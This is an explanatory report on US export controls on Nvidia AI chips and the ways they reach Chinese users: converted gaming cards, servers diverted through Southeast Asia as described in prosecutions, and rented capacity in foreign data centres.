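A high-end gaming card can do serious AI work because its processor is the same kind of chip that Nvidia sells to data centres. To draw one frame of a game, a graphics processor performs the same short calculation for millions of pixels at once. Running an AI model similarly involves repeating simple multiplications and additions across enormous grids of numbers. Since 2018, Nvidia's gaming chips have also included circuits made for this arithmetic. Games use these circuits to sharpen images and generate extra frames.

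Some gaming and data-centre products share a die. The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card from 2022 until early 2025, uses the AD102 die. The L40 and L40S data-centre cards use it too, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17*.

A gaming card falls short of an AI chip like the H100 mostly in the parts outside the processor. The 4090 has 24 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory, which moves about 1 terabyte a second. Both figures are less than a third of the H100's. The 4090 also has no fast link to other cards, only the standard slot that connects it to a PC. Its cooler is poorly suited to a server because it is designed for a roomy case with one card in it.

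### The data-centre test

The RTX 4090 performs 660 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) multiplies that by 8, giving about 5,300, a tenth above the main threshold of 4,800. The RTX 5090, which replaced it in January 2025, performs about 838 trillion, for a TPP of about 6,700. Nvidia made slower "D" versions of both for China. The 4090 D could go on sale there because its TPP was below 4,800, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*.

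| Card | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Against the 4,800 threshold | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 660 | about 5,300 | 10% above | 24 GB |
| RTX 4090 D | 588 | about 4,700 | 2% below | 24 GB |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | about 6,700 | 40% above | 32 GB |
| RTX 5090 D | 594 | about 4,750 | 1% below | 32 GB |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 594 | about 4,750 | 1% below | 24 GB |

The V2 has less memory, and its memory is slower, at 1,344 gigabytes a second instead of 1,792. The likely reason is the licence requirement of April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a licence for chips with a memory speed of 1,400 gigabytes a second or more, and the V2 is just below that limit.

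*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has an exclusion for chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The 4090 D falls under this exclusion, but it would be controlled if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Its die of about 609 square millimetres gives it a performance density of 7.7, and BIS controls dense chips from a TPP of 1,600 upwards. Two cards with the same die and speed can therefore need different treatment because of how they are marketed.

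The test mattered in practice within days of the rule's release in October 2023. Nvidia's first filing to investors named the RTX 4090 among the affected products, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports*. The government then told Nvidia that the restrictions on data-centre products with a TPP of at least 4,800 applied immediately, almost four weeks early. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the L40S among those products but not the 4090, so Nvidia could keep shipping the gaming card to China until 17 November.

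### The exception for consumer chips

A gaming card with a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800 can sometimes still go to China without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which it described as being for "consumer-grade" chips, though it also covers some weaker data-centre chips. *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 days before the first shipment. The exporter submits the chip's TPP, its performance density and a data sheet or similar document showing how the maker designs and markets it. BIS then either confirms that the exporter may use the exception or requires a licence application. The exception does not override the Entity List or the controls on military users.

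The exception is nearly useless for retail sales of the 4090 in China, though on paper it should have allowed them to continue. BIS's guidance, *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, allows only one end user per notification and bars distributors from being a party. Gaming cards reach their buyers through distributors and shops, so an exporter would have to file a separate notification for each gamer. This helps explain why Nvidia redesigned the card instead. The exception is better suited to a buyer such as a film studio that wants 200 cards for its own computers. It was still in the regulations in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules.

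The 4090's legal status is less clear after a conversion. A companion exception allows owners to transfer consumer chips within China, but not powerful chips designed or marketed for data centres. If a workshop rebuilds a 4090 for servers and markets it for that use, the exception arguably no longer covers the card. BIS would have trouble enforcing that reading against a workshop in Shenzhen.

### How workshops convert a card

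The first conversions to attract wide attention came in late 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers took retail 4090s apart, removed the processor and memory chips, and soldered them onto a new circuit board. They then fitted a "blower", a single fan that pushes air along the card and out at one end, as server cooling requires. Retail 4090s can take up as many as four expansion slots, but the converted cards took up two, so at least four of them could fit side by side in one machine. The factories sold the leftover boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50.

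A later video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows a more industrial version of the conversion, using the RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms removing the chips, machines placing them on new boards, and automated soldering and inspection. The new board has its power connector at the end of the card, where it is easier to reach in a server rack. The changes allow many cards to sit close together without overheating, but they don't make the processor faster.

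Some workshops also increase the memory, which does change what the card can do. A 4090 normally has 24 gigabytes on one side of its board, but a replacement board with memory chips on both sides can hold 48. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters from the hardware channel Gamers Nexus travelled around Asia and found independent repair shops salvaging chips from dead boards and modifying cards by hand. This is better evidence than most because they met the people doing the work.

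### How many cards

No public source gives a reliable total for converted cards. The best-known figure comes from a January 2024 Financial Times report, in which a factory manager said the plant had converted more than 4,000 cards in December 2023. That number is plausible for a plant that was busy just after the ban, but it covers one month at one site and cannot support an estimate of annual or industry-wide output.

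The 2023 factory visit is weaker evidence of scale. It comes from a Baidu Tieba forum user whose photographs showed pallets of 4090s from several brands. Those cards had reportedly arrived before the ban. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, adds that Nvidia was thought to have prioritized shipping 4090s to China before the deadline. If so, much of the first wave of conversions used cards that had entered China lawfully.

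The 5090 is different because US rules never allowed the full version on general sale in China. Sarfraz Khan, in *A Huge Inventory Of GeForce RTX 5090 Is Getting Turned Into AI*, estimates that the plant in the Bilibili video had "probably" converted thousands. TechRadar also reports thousands, but from the same video, so it is not independent confirmation. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA’s “Banned” RTX 5090s Mysteriously Surface in China*, cites a Reddit post about a large shipment of MSI and Gigabyte cards whose boxes lacked the "v2" label of the permitted model. These sightings make it very likely that full 5090s have reached China in bulk, and most were probably exported in violation of US law. The evidence doesn't support an estimate in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

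Even a good count of cards would not measure how much computing they did. In spring 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, citing DigiTimes, reported that some data centres were reselling 48-gigabyte 4090 Ds because they had too little work for them. Less than 20% of capacity was in use, but a data centre needed to use more than 70% to make a profit.

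### The trade in 2026

By 2026 the surplus was gone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* cites industry insiders who told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies had bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards for AI in a year. This is the largest figure for the trade, but it combines gaming cards with workstation cards and doesn't show how many were rebuilt. It mostly measures lawful buying, since Tom's Hardware describes the chips as compliant with export controls. If every card were at the TPP limit of 4,800, a million of them would have the combined TPP of about 300,000 H100s. The real total is presumably lower, because many of the cards are slower than that.

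The most wanted product of this kind is now the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered millions of them in the autumn. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) puts the price at about $11,400 a card and total Chinese orders above 6 million. One source said that Nvidia could make no more than 3 million worldwide in 2027. Stan reports that the buyers mainly want the cards for inference and that commercial deliveries will begin in the first quarter of 2027. A year earlier, Chinese firms had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they still hoped that Washington would let them buy something better.

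Nvidia may deliver even fewer of the new cards than it first suggested. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported that the company could fill 1% of the order, which would be about 61,000 cards at $11,400 each. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, also describes a shortage of compliant cards. These shortages leave plenty of business for conversion workshops and smugglers.

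In the autumn, US prosecutors accused the head of a California technology company of using false paperwork to smuggle more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China. Connor (2026) reports in *RTX 5090 and RTX 4090 GPUs named in alleged $300 million NVIDIA* that the case names these two gaming cards, which suggests that American investigators now treat them as part of the AI server trade. The $300 million is the value of the whole alleged scheme, not of the gaming cards alone.

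### Eight converted cards against an H100 server

The 48-gigabyte 4090 D had a reported price of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan (about $2,735 to $5,470) in spring 2025, which makes it useful for comparison. Press reports have usually put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. The table excludes the cost of the server around the chips.

| | Eight converted RTX 4090 Ds | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TPP | about 37,700 | about 126,700 |
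| Combined memory | 384 GB | 640 GB |
| Combined memory speed | about 8 TB a second | about 27 TB a second |
| Link speed per chip, both directions | about 64 GB a second | 900 GB a second |
| Price of the chips or cards | $22,000 to $44,000 | $200,000 to $320,000 |

The converted cards offer 1.4 to 4.3 times as much TPP per dollar, and their advantage in memory per dollar is even larger. They use about twice as much electricity for the same computation, but that matters less to a buyer who cannot get an H100.

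The modified cards are well suited to inference with medium-sized models. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, which just fits on one H100, fits on two of the 48-gigabyte cards with 26 gigabytes to spare. To produce each word, the first card reads its half of the model from memory and then the second reads the other half, which takes about 0.07 seconds in total. One user could therefore get at most about 14 words a second, which is well above reading speed, compared with about 48 on a single H100. The two gaming cards exchange only about 16 kilobytes per word, so the slow link between them hardly matters. With the original 24 gigabytes per card, the same model would need at least three cards and leave almost no room for intermediate results, which is why workshops double the memory.

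Training is harder on gaming cards because the chips must combine their corrections after every step. For a model with 7 billion parameters and two bytes per correction, each of eight chips sends about 25 gigabytes per step using the usual method. That takes about 0.8 seconds over the gaming card's link and 0.05 seconds over the H100's. The delay is tolerable inside one server, especially when adapting an existing model to a new task. It becomes a serious obstacle with larger models spread over hundreds of servers.

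TPP also overstates how useful gaming cards are for training. According to Nvidia's specifications, the 4090 performs about 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the more accurate mode that training normally uses, compared with about 990 trillion for the H100. By that measure the 4090 has a sixth of the H100's performance, while its TPP implies a third. A company with a warehouse of converted cards could use them to serve a popular chatbot, but they would be poorly suited to training a frontier model.

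### The PlayStation precedents

Governments have worried about game hardware before. In April 2000 the Japanese trade ministry placed the PlayStation 2 under export rules for goods with possible military uses, because officials thought its graphics were good enough to help guide a missile. Sony needed permission to ship the console abroad in quantity and evidently got it, since the PlayStation 2 went on sale in the United States that October and became one of the best-selling consoles ever made. Its capabilities soon became ordinary, and export controls had little chance of keeping a product owned by millions of households from a determined army.

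The US Air Force later showed that the worry was reasonable. In 2010 its research laboratory in Rome, New York, completed the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer built around roughly 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles, for about $2 million. The laboratory used it for work such as processing radar images, which is easy to split into separate pieces. Sony sold the consoles cheaply because it expected to profit from games. They had little memory and slow network connections, so the cluster worked best on jobs that seldom required the consoles to exchange data. Converted gaming cards have the same strengths and weaknesses.

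A manufacturer can close such a route, as Sony did in April 2010 with a software update that removed the option to install another operating system on the PlayStation 3. Owners of existing clusters could keep them working by refusing the update, but replacement consoles became harder to find.

### Tighter limits and ordinary buyers

The first argument for tighter limits is that the data-centre test depends on how a chip is designed and marketed, while the actual buyers include internet companies that want workstation cards for inference. BIS seems to have anticipated this problem, because its 2023 rule asked the public how to define chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres more specifically. Inference is also a larger part of AI than it was in 2023, so hardware that is bad at training can still be valuable.

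The simplest change would be to lower the TPP limit for gaming cards. A limit of 2,400, for example, would block sales to China of the RTX 5080 ($999 at launch, with a TPP of about 3,600) and the RTX 5070 Ti ($749, about 2,800), but still allow the RTX 5070 (about 2,000). An AI company would need more than twice as many 5070s to match a set of 5090 Ds, along with more servers and electricity. A large company could afford the extra expense, but Chinese gamers would have to do without the faster cards.

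A stricter limit on gaming cards would also affect buyers outside China. After the 2023 ban, the price of an RTX 4090 rose above $2,700 in China and reached $2,000 in the United States, 25% over its recommended price, before falling back. The older RTX 3090 went up 40% in China. By September 2026 the cheapest 5090s in the United States cost more than $5,000, against a launch price of $1,999, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Chinese conversions are only part of the reason, since companies everywhere want these cards for AI. A limit that kept 5090s out of China might leave more for American gamers, but the 2023 price rises suggest that announcing one would first set off a rush to buy.

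A technical restriction could in theory limit the use of gaming cards for AI without affecting gamers. In 2023, BIS asked for designs that would stop chips from working together in large numbers, and gave the example of a group of up to 256 processors that could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside it. Such a limit wouldn't affect a gaming PC. But an earlier Nvidia restriction on gaming cards failed. In 2021, the company halved the speed at which the RTX 3060 could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers, and within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the restriction. By 2022, mining programs could completely bypass later versions. A restriction on AI use would have to be built into the die, because the conversion workshops replace nearly everything else.

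The strongest objection to a lower limit is that it would be inconsistent with the rest of US policy, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) now considers licences for chips with up to three times the TPP of a 5090. It makes little sense to stop a student in Chengdu from buying a $999 card while licensing H200s for Tencent. If Washington wants to restrict this route, a rule based on the buyer and the quantity would do less harm. An internet company's order for a million workstation cards is easy to recognise, and BIS could require a licence for it without affecting retail sales. Large buyers might split their orders among distributors, but they would have to do so thousands of times.

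## AI servers diverted to China through other countries

The largest smuggling cases involve complete AI servers. A company outside China buys the servers, usually with paperwork that looks lawful, and they are then sent to the mainland. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and a full rack of Blackwell chips weighs more than a tonne, so smugglers need warehouses, freight companies and customs forms. They also need a buyer with a believable reason to order hundreds or thousands of servers.

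The profits help explain why people take the risk. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the server maker's price. In one deal, about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million, when the maker would have charged about $50 million.

### Who knows where a server is going

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur orders 500 eight-chip servers and has secretly agreed to pass them to a buyer in Shenzhen. Nvidia sells the chips to a server maker, but it often learns the final customer's name because its best chips are scarce and it checks large orders. According to prosecutors in Taiwan, anyone buying more than eight high-end servers must accept a visit from company staff. Nvidia may therefore have seen the cloud company's data centre, but it would not know about the secret agreement unless one of its employees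 was involved.

The server maker has the purchase order, the delivery address and a statement of who will use the machines, so its compliance staff can compare the order with the buyer's premises. An H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 5 megawatts, and a buyer with much less power than that cannot be planning to run them all. In this example, the cloud company knew when it signed the statement that the servers would go elsewhere.

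When a distributor handles the sale, the server maker relies on it to name the final user. The distributor can lie by naming a real company that has never heard of the order, or it may unknowingly pass on a customer's lie.

The declared buyer knows best whether the servers will stay in the declared country. Some buyers are shell companies that never intended to keep them. Others may be real cloud businesses that ordered more servers than they could rent out and accepted a good offer for them months later. Their declarations would have been true when signed, so no check at the time of sale would have caught the resale.

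The freight company knows the collection address, the delivery address and the declared contents, but it doesn't normally open the boxes. If boxes of AI servers leave Kuala Lumpur for Hong Kong labelled as ordinary computer parts, the customs form is also false. Even a carrier that knows it is moving servers to China can't tell whether the shipment needs a licence unless it knows which chips they contain.

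The Chinese customer knows which chips it received but may not know how they reached China, and it has little reason to ask. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers there can advertise for customers and talk to journalists.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to send its servers to China without licences. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer".

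The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers containing H100, H200 and B200 chips as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

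Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also claim that most of Company-1's orders went to China, because the firm had nowhere to store or use so many servers, but they have not given a dollar figure for those orders. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth was diverted.

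Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought about 16,000. If the allegation is true, Company-1 moved more chips to China in a few weeks than ByteDance obtained under American licences over a summer, which was roughly 10,000.

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

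Prosecutors say that the men put thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real ones, in Company-1's warehouses for auditors to find after the real servers had left for China. The Justice Department published photographs of dummies from an audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported by the Californian television station KEYT, one auditor never saw the dummies in person, and Sun sent pictures while the auditor was elsewhere "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

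Some of the same dummies allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. The dummies could pass because the inspection depended on counting machines and reading labels, but trying to switch one on would have exposed it.

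Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed but does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Liaw was awaiting trial in December, and Chang remains a fugitive.

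Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the men had deceived the company. Super Micro cut ties with all three, and its independent directors began investigating the affair and the company's export compliance. The compliance holds partly support Liang's account, since the alleged scheme involved deceiving Super Micro's own staff. But Liaw was a director and senior vice president, so the alleged deception also came from near the top of the company.

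On 8 December prosecutors announced an expanded indictment that added a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who runs several companies. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), he arranged shipments to China and used his companies to hide whom the servers were for. The department told reporters that one of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao is also a fugitive. The new indictment connects the Super Micro case to Megaspeed, which had already attracted attention for the number of Nvidia chips it was importing.

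### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, has run data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in the region. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed had a complicated ownership structure and said the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

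The imports contained at least 136,000 processors. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors, so about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, were missing. Epoch AI values the missing chips at about $1.7 billion and thinks most of them were Blackwells.

The difference does not prove that Megaspeed sent 50,000 chips to China. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a data centre, or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold some to another company in the region. Epoch AI's model therefore includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China. But 50,000 processors are a lot to have in transit, and a company with an innocent explanation could have shown where they were.

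Press reports placed a rack of Blackwell chips in Shanghai, but Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that made it, says it shipped the rack to Malaysia. If both accounts are correct, someone moved the rack to China after Gigabyte delivered it. That would be evidence of a route from Malaysia to the mainland, though one rack is little evidence of what happened to the other missing chips.

Megaspeed has said that it follows the law, including US export controls. In 2025 Nvidia defended its customer, saying that its own inquiry and visits to several sites had given it no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the products. Nvidia later put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list. Fortune reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes. The US government has put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit on the Entity List.

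Authorities in Singapore detained a former Megaspeed executive, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026). The Justice Department says it had been investigating with the FBI and the Commerce Department for more than a year before the December indictment. Oreskovic writes that the indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

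Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers, then coordinated their shipment to China. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The new indictment charges Shao, Liaw and Chang. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and Oreskovic notes that prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement.

The indictment makes it much more likely that some Megaspeed servers went to China, but it may not explain the missing 50,000 chips. If Shao ordered servers through his own companies to hide Megaspeed's role, those servers might never have appeared in Megaspeed's import records. Epoch AI wrote in April that Megaspeed seemed to be a different firm from Company-1, with different suppliers. Both claims could still be true, since the same brokers might have worked for several buyers.

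### Prosecutions in Taiwan, Singapore and the United States

In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally exporting servers containing B300s, a newer Blackwell chip. The defendants included an Nvidia manager and two people from Super Micro. Prosecutors cited in ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) say 74 servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. An attempt to send another 56 failed, and those servers are still in Taiwan.

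At eight chips each, 74 servers would contain about 590 chips, far fewer than in the Super Micro case. The Taiwanese case matters more for what it suggests about Nvidia's own controls than for its size. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. They also said some defendants created fake websites and some set up the Japanese company that handled eight of the servers. Eight servers was the largest order that would not have required a site visit, though nobody has said publicly that the defendants chose the number for that reason.

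Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of its two former employees.

Another large case involves 917 servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore's government said at the time that it did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier can be a crime under its own law, wherever the servers end up.

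The 917 servers would contain about 7,300 chips if each held the usual eight. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions has two entries that appear to belong to this case, with a combined value of $390 million and about 15,600 chips, or $25,000 a chip. If the 917 servers account for the whole $390 million, Epoch AI's chip count is about double what it should be. Each server would then have cost about $425,000, which is plausible for a complete H100 machine with its memory, ordinary processors and network equipment.

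American prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases:

- A Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Epoch AI reports, based on the plea deal, that 1,776 of the H100s involved are believed to have reached China.
- In Florida, prosecutors charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the case, which Epoch AI lists as involving 400 A100s. The defendants allegedly used a company called Janford Realtor, which prosecutors said had never been involved in a property deal.
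- Another three people allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*.

Press accounts disagree about whether the head of a California technology company has been convicted or only charged in a $300 million case that also involves gaming cards. The accusations are best treated as unproven until the Justice Department confirms which is true.

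The cases differ greatly in size, and the numbers do not all measure the same thing.

| Case | Chips | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | Estimated chips in all servers sold to Company-1 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | Known imports minus the chips Nvidia catalogued |
| Singapore and Malaysia | about 7,300 | 917 servers, assuming eight chips each |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Chips believed to have reached China |
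| Taiwan | about 590 | 74 servers that reached China, assuming eight chips each |
| Florida | 400 | Chips in the alleged scheme |

The two largest numbers are the least certain because they include chips that may never have gone to China. The Hao Global figure is much smaller but is supported by a guilty plea. The column's total would therefore be a poor estimate of how many chips have reached China.

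### Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that people smuggle Nvidia's chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Members of both parties questioned him about smuggling and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify his chip sales to China.

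Huang said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". That reasonably describes some cases. If a small American firm buys a few hundred chips from a reseller and ships them to China, Nvidia may never learn the firm's name.

Huang's phrase fits the Megaspeed case less well. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia, which would make it a customer. Nvidia also visited Megaspeed's data centres and counted its servers. In the Taiwan case, an Nvidia manager is accused of approving the release of the chips. Neither case shows that Nvidia's leaders knew of any smuggling, but in both, Nvidia was much closer to the alleged diversion than Huang's phrase suggests.

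### Single servers, university orders and suitcases

Some restricted chips travel in much smaller quantities. In trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than 3% of the value of what Company-1 allegedly sent to China in a few weeks. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server.

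C4ADS considers its findings an undercount, and it is very likely right. It could count only shipments whose records openly identified the chips, so it would have missed servers that smugglers repacked in unmarked boxes and falsely described. The 50 shipments may therefore come mostly from traders who were careless or did not expect checks.

The group also looked at Chinese government purchasing records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of much larger contracts covering many products, and the sellers were often regional companies with no evident authorisation to sell Nvidia products. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government or the defence industry.

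C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes a contract that included four A100s, awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned telecoms research institute. It also reports that Shanghai Maritime University had invited bids for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards for remote control of a container terminal, but had not yet awarded a contract.

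These records are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence of recent smuggling. Nvidia once sold all three models lawfully in China, so a dealer could have supplied old or second-hand stock. The records would be stronger evidence of smuggling if they listed chips that Nvidia was already barred from selling in China when it made them.

In the smallest documented consignment, a Chinese student carried six Nvidia chips home from Singapore in his luggage and was paid about $100 per chip, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024. Epoch AI lists them as A100s, which together have about as much computing power as two H100s. By Epoch AI's figures, it would take about 15,000 such trips to match the $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case. The newest chips are harder to carry this way because Nvidia mostly sells them on large boards or in complete systems.

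Small consignments could still add up. In the same investigation, the Journal found more than 70 dealers in China advertising restricted chips, and many said they could get dozens a month. If 70 dealers each sold 30 chips a month, they would sell about 25,000 a year. It is unclear how many of those chips would have come from travellers. A dealer may have bought chips from someone who diverted several hundred servers, so adding dealers' sales to bulk shipments could count the same chips twice.

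Investigators are more likely to find bulk shipments than chips carried by travellers. An order for thousands of servers creates purchase records, leases, bank transfers and site visits, and one cooperative witness can reveal years of earlier shipments. A traveller with a few chips in a suitcase leaves almost no records, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that few people smuggle chips this way.

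Bulk diversion matters more for advanced AI than small-scale smuggling does. A company that wants to train a large model needs thousands of matching chips, along with the servers and network equipment to connect them, and would struggle to assemble these from small smuggled shipments. Small purchases can still supply a university laboratory that needs only four A100s, since it can buy them from whichever dealer has some.

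## Renting restricted chips in data centres outside China

A Chinese company that needs thousands of AI chips can rent them in a foreign data centre, in a country such as Malaysia or Japan, and use them over the internet. This is called remote access. Unlike in smuggling, the chips stay outside China, and only data and results cross the border. Remote access was generally lawful until November 2026.

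Engineers can use a rented chip much as they would use one in their own building. A team in Beijing might upload its training data and software to servers in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The team monitors the training remotely, which may take weeks, and then downloads the finished model. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters is a 70-gigabyte file, which takes less than ten minutes to download at one gigabit a second. The company can then run the model on weaker chips at home, even if it loses access to the rented ones.

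There are often several companies between the chips and their user. A property developer may own the building and its power supply, and a cloud company may own the servers inside and rent them to the Chinese customer. Ownership of the chips mattered a great deal under US law.

### Why renting was lawful

The legal position dates from January 2009, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that a company providing computing capacity was not the exporter of the data its customers produced with it (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). In 2014 BIS added that letting customers use software online was not an export if they did not download it. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre could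 therefore give remote access to customers in countries where it could not have sent the chips.

BIS wrote these opinions about particular cases, years before anyone trained a large language model, and kept the same position when it began restricting AI chips in 2022. ByteDance therefore needed a licence to own an H100 in Malaysia, because its headquarters are in Beijing, but could rent one from a Malaysian company without a licence.

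BIS could have put conditions on chip exports that limited who could use the chips remotely, but it had not done so, according to Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). It could have attached such conditions only to an export licence, and shipments to Malaysia typically did not need one.

### What Chinese companies have rented

The largest named deal is ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud would own and run the chips, in 500 racks worth about $2.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Aolani had been renting H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but it had only about $100 million of hardware, so the new cluster would make it about 25 times larger. It was unclear who was paying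 for the expansion. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

Nvidia had no objection to the Malaysian deal. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the export rules "by design" allowed companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries, and that winning their business would bring tens of billions of dollars to the United States.

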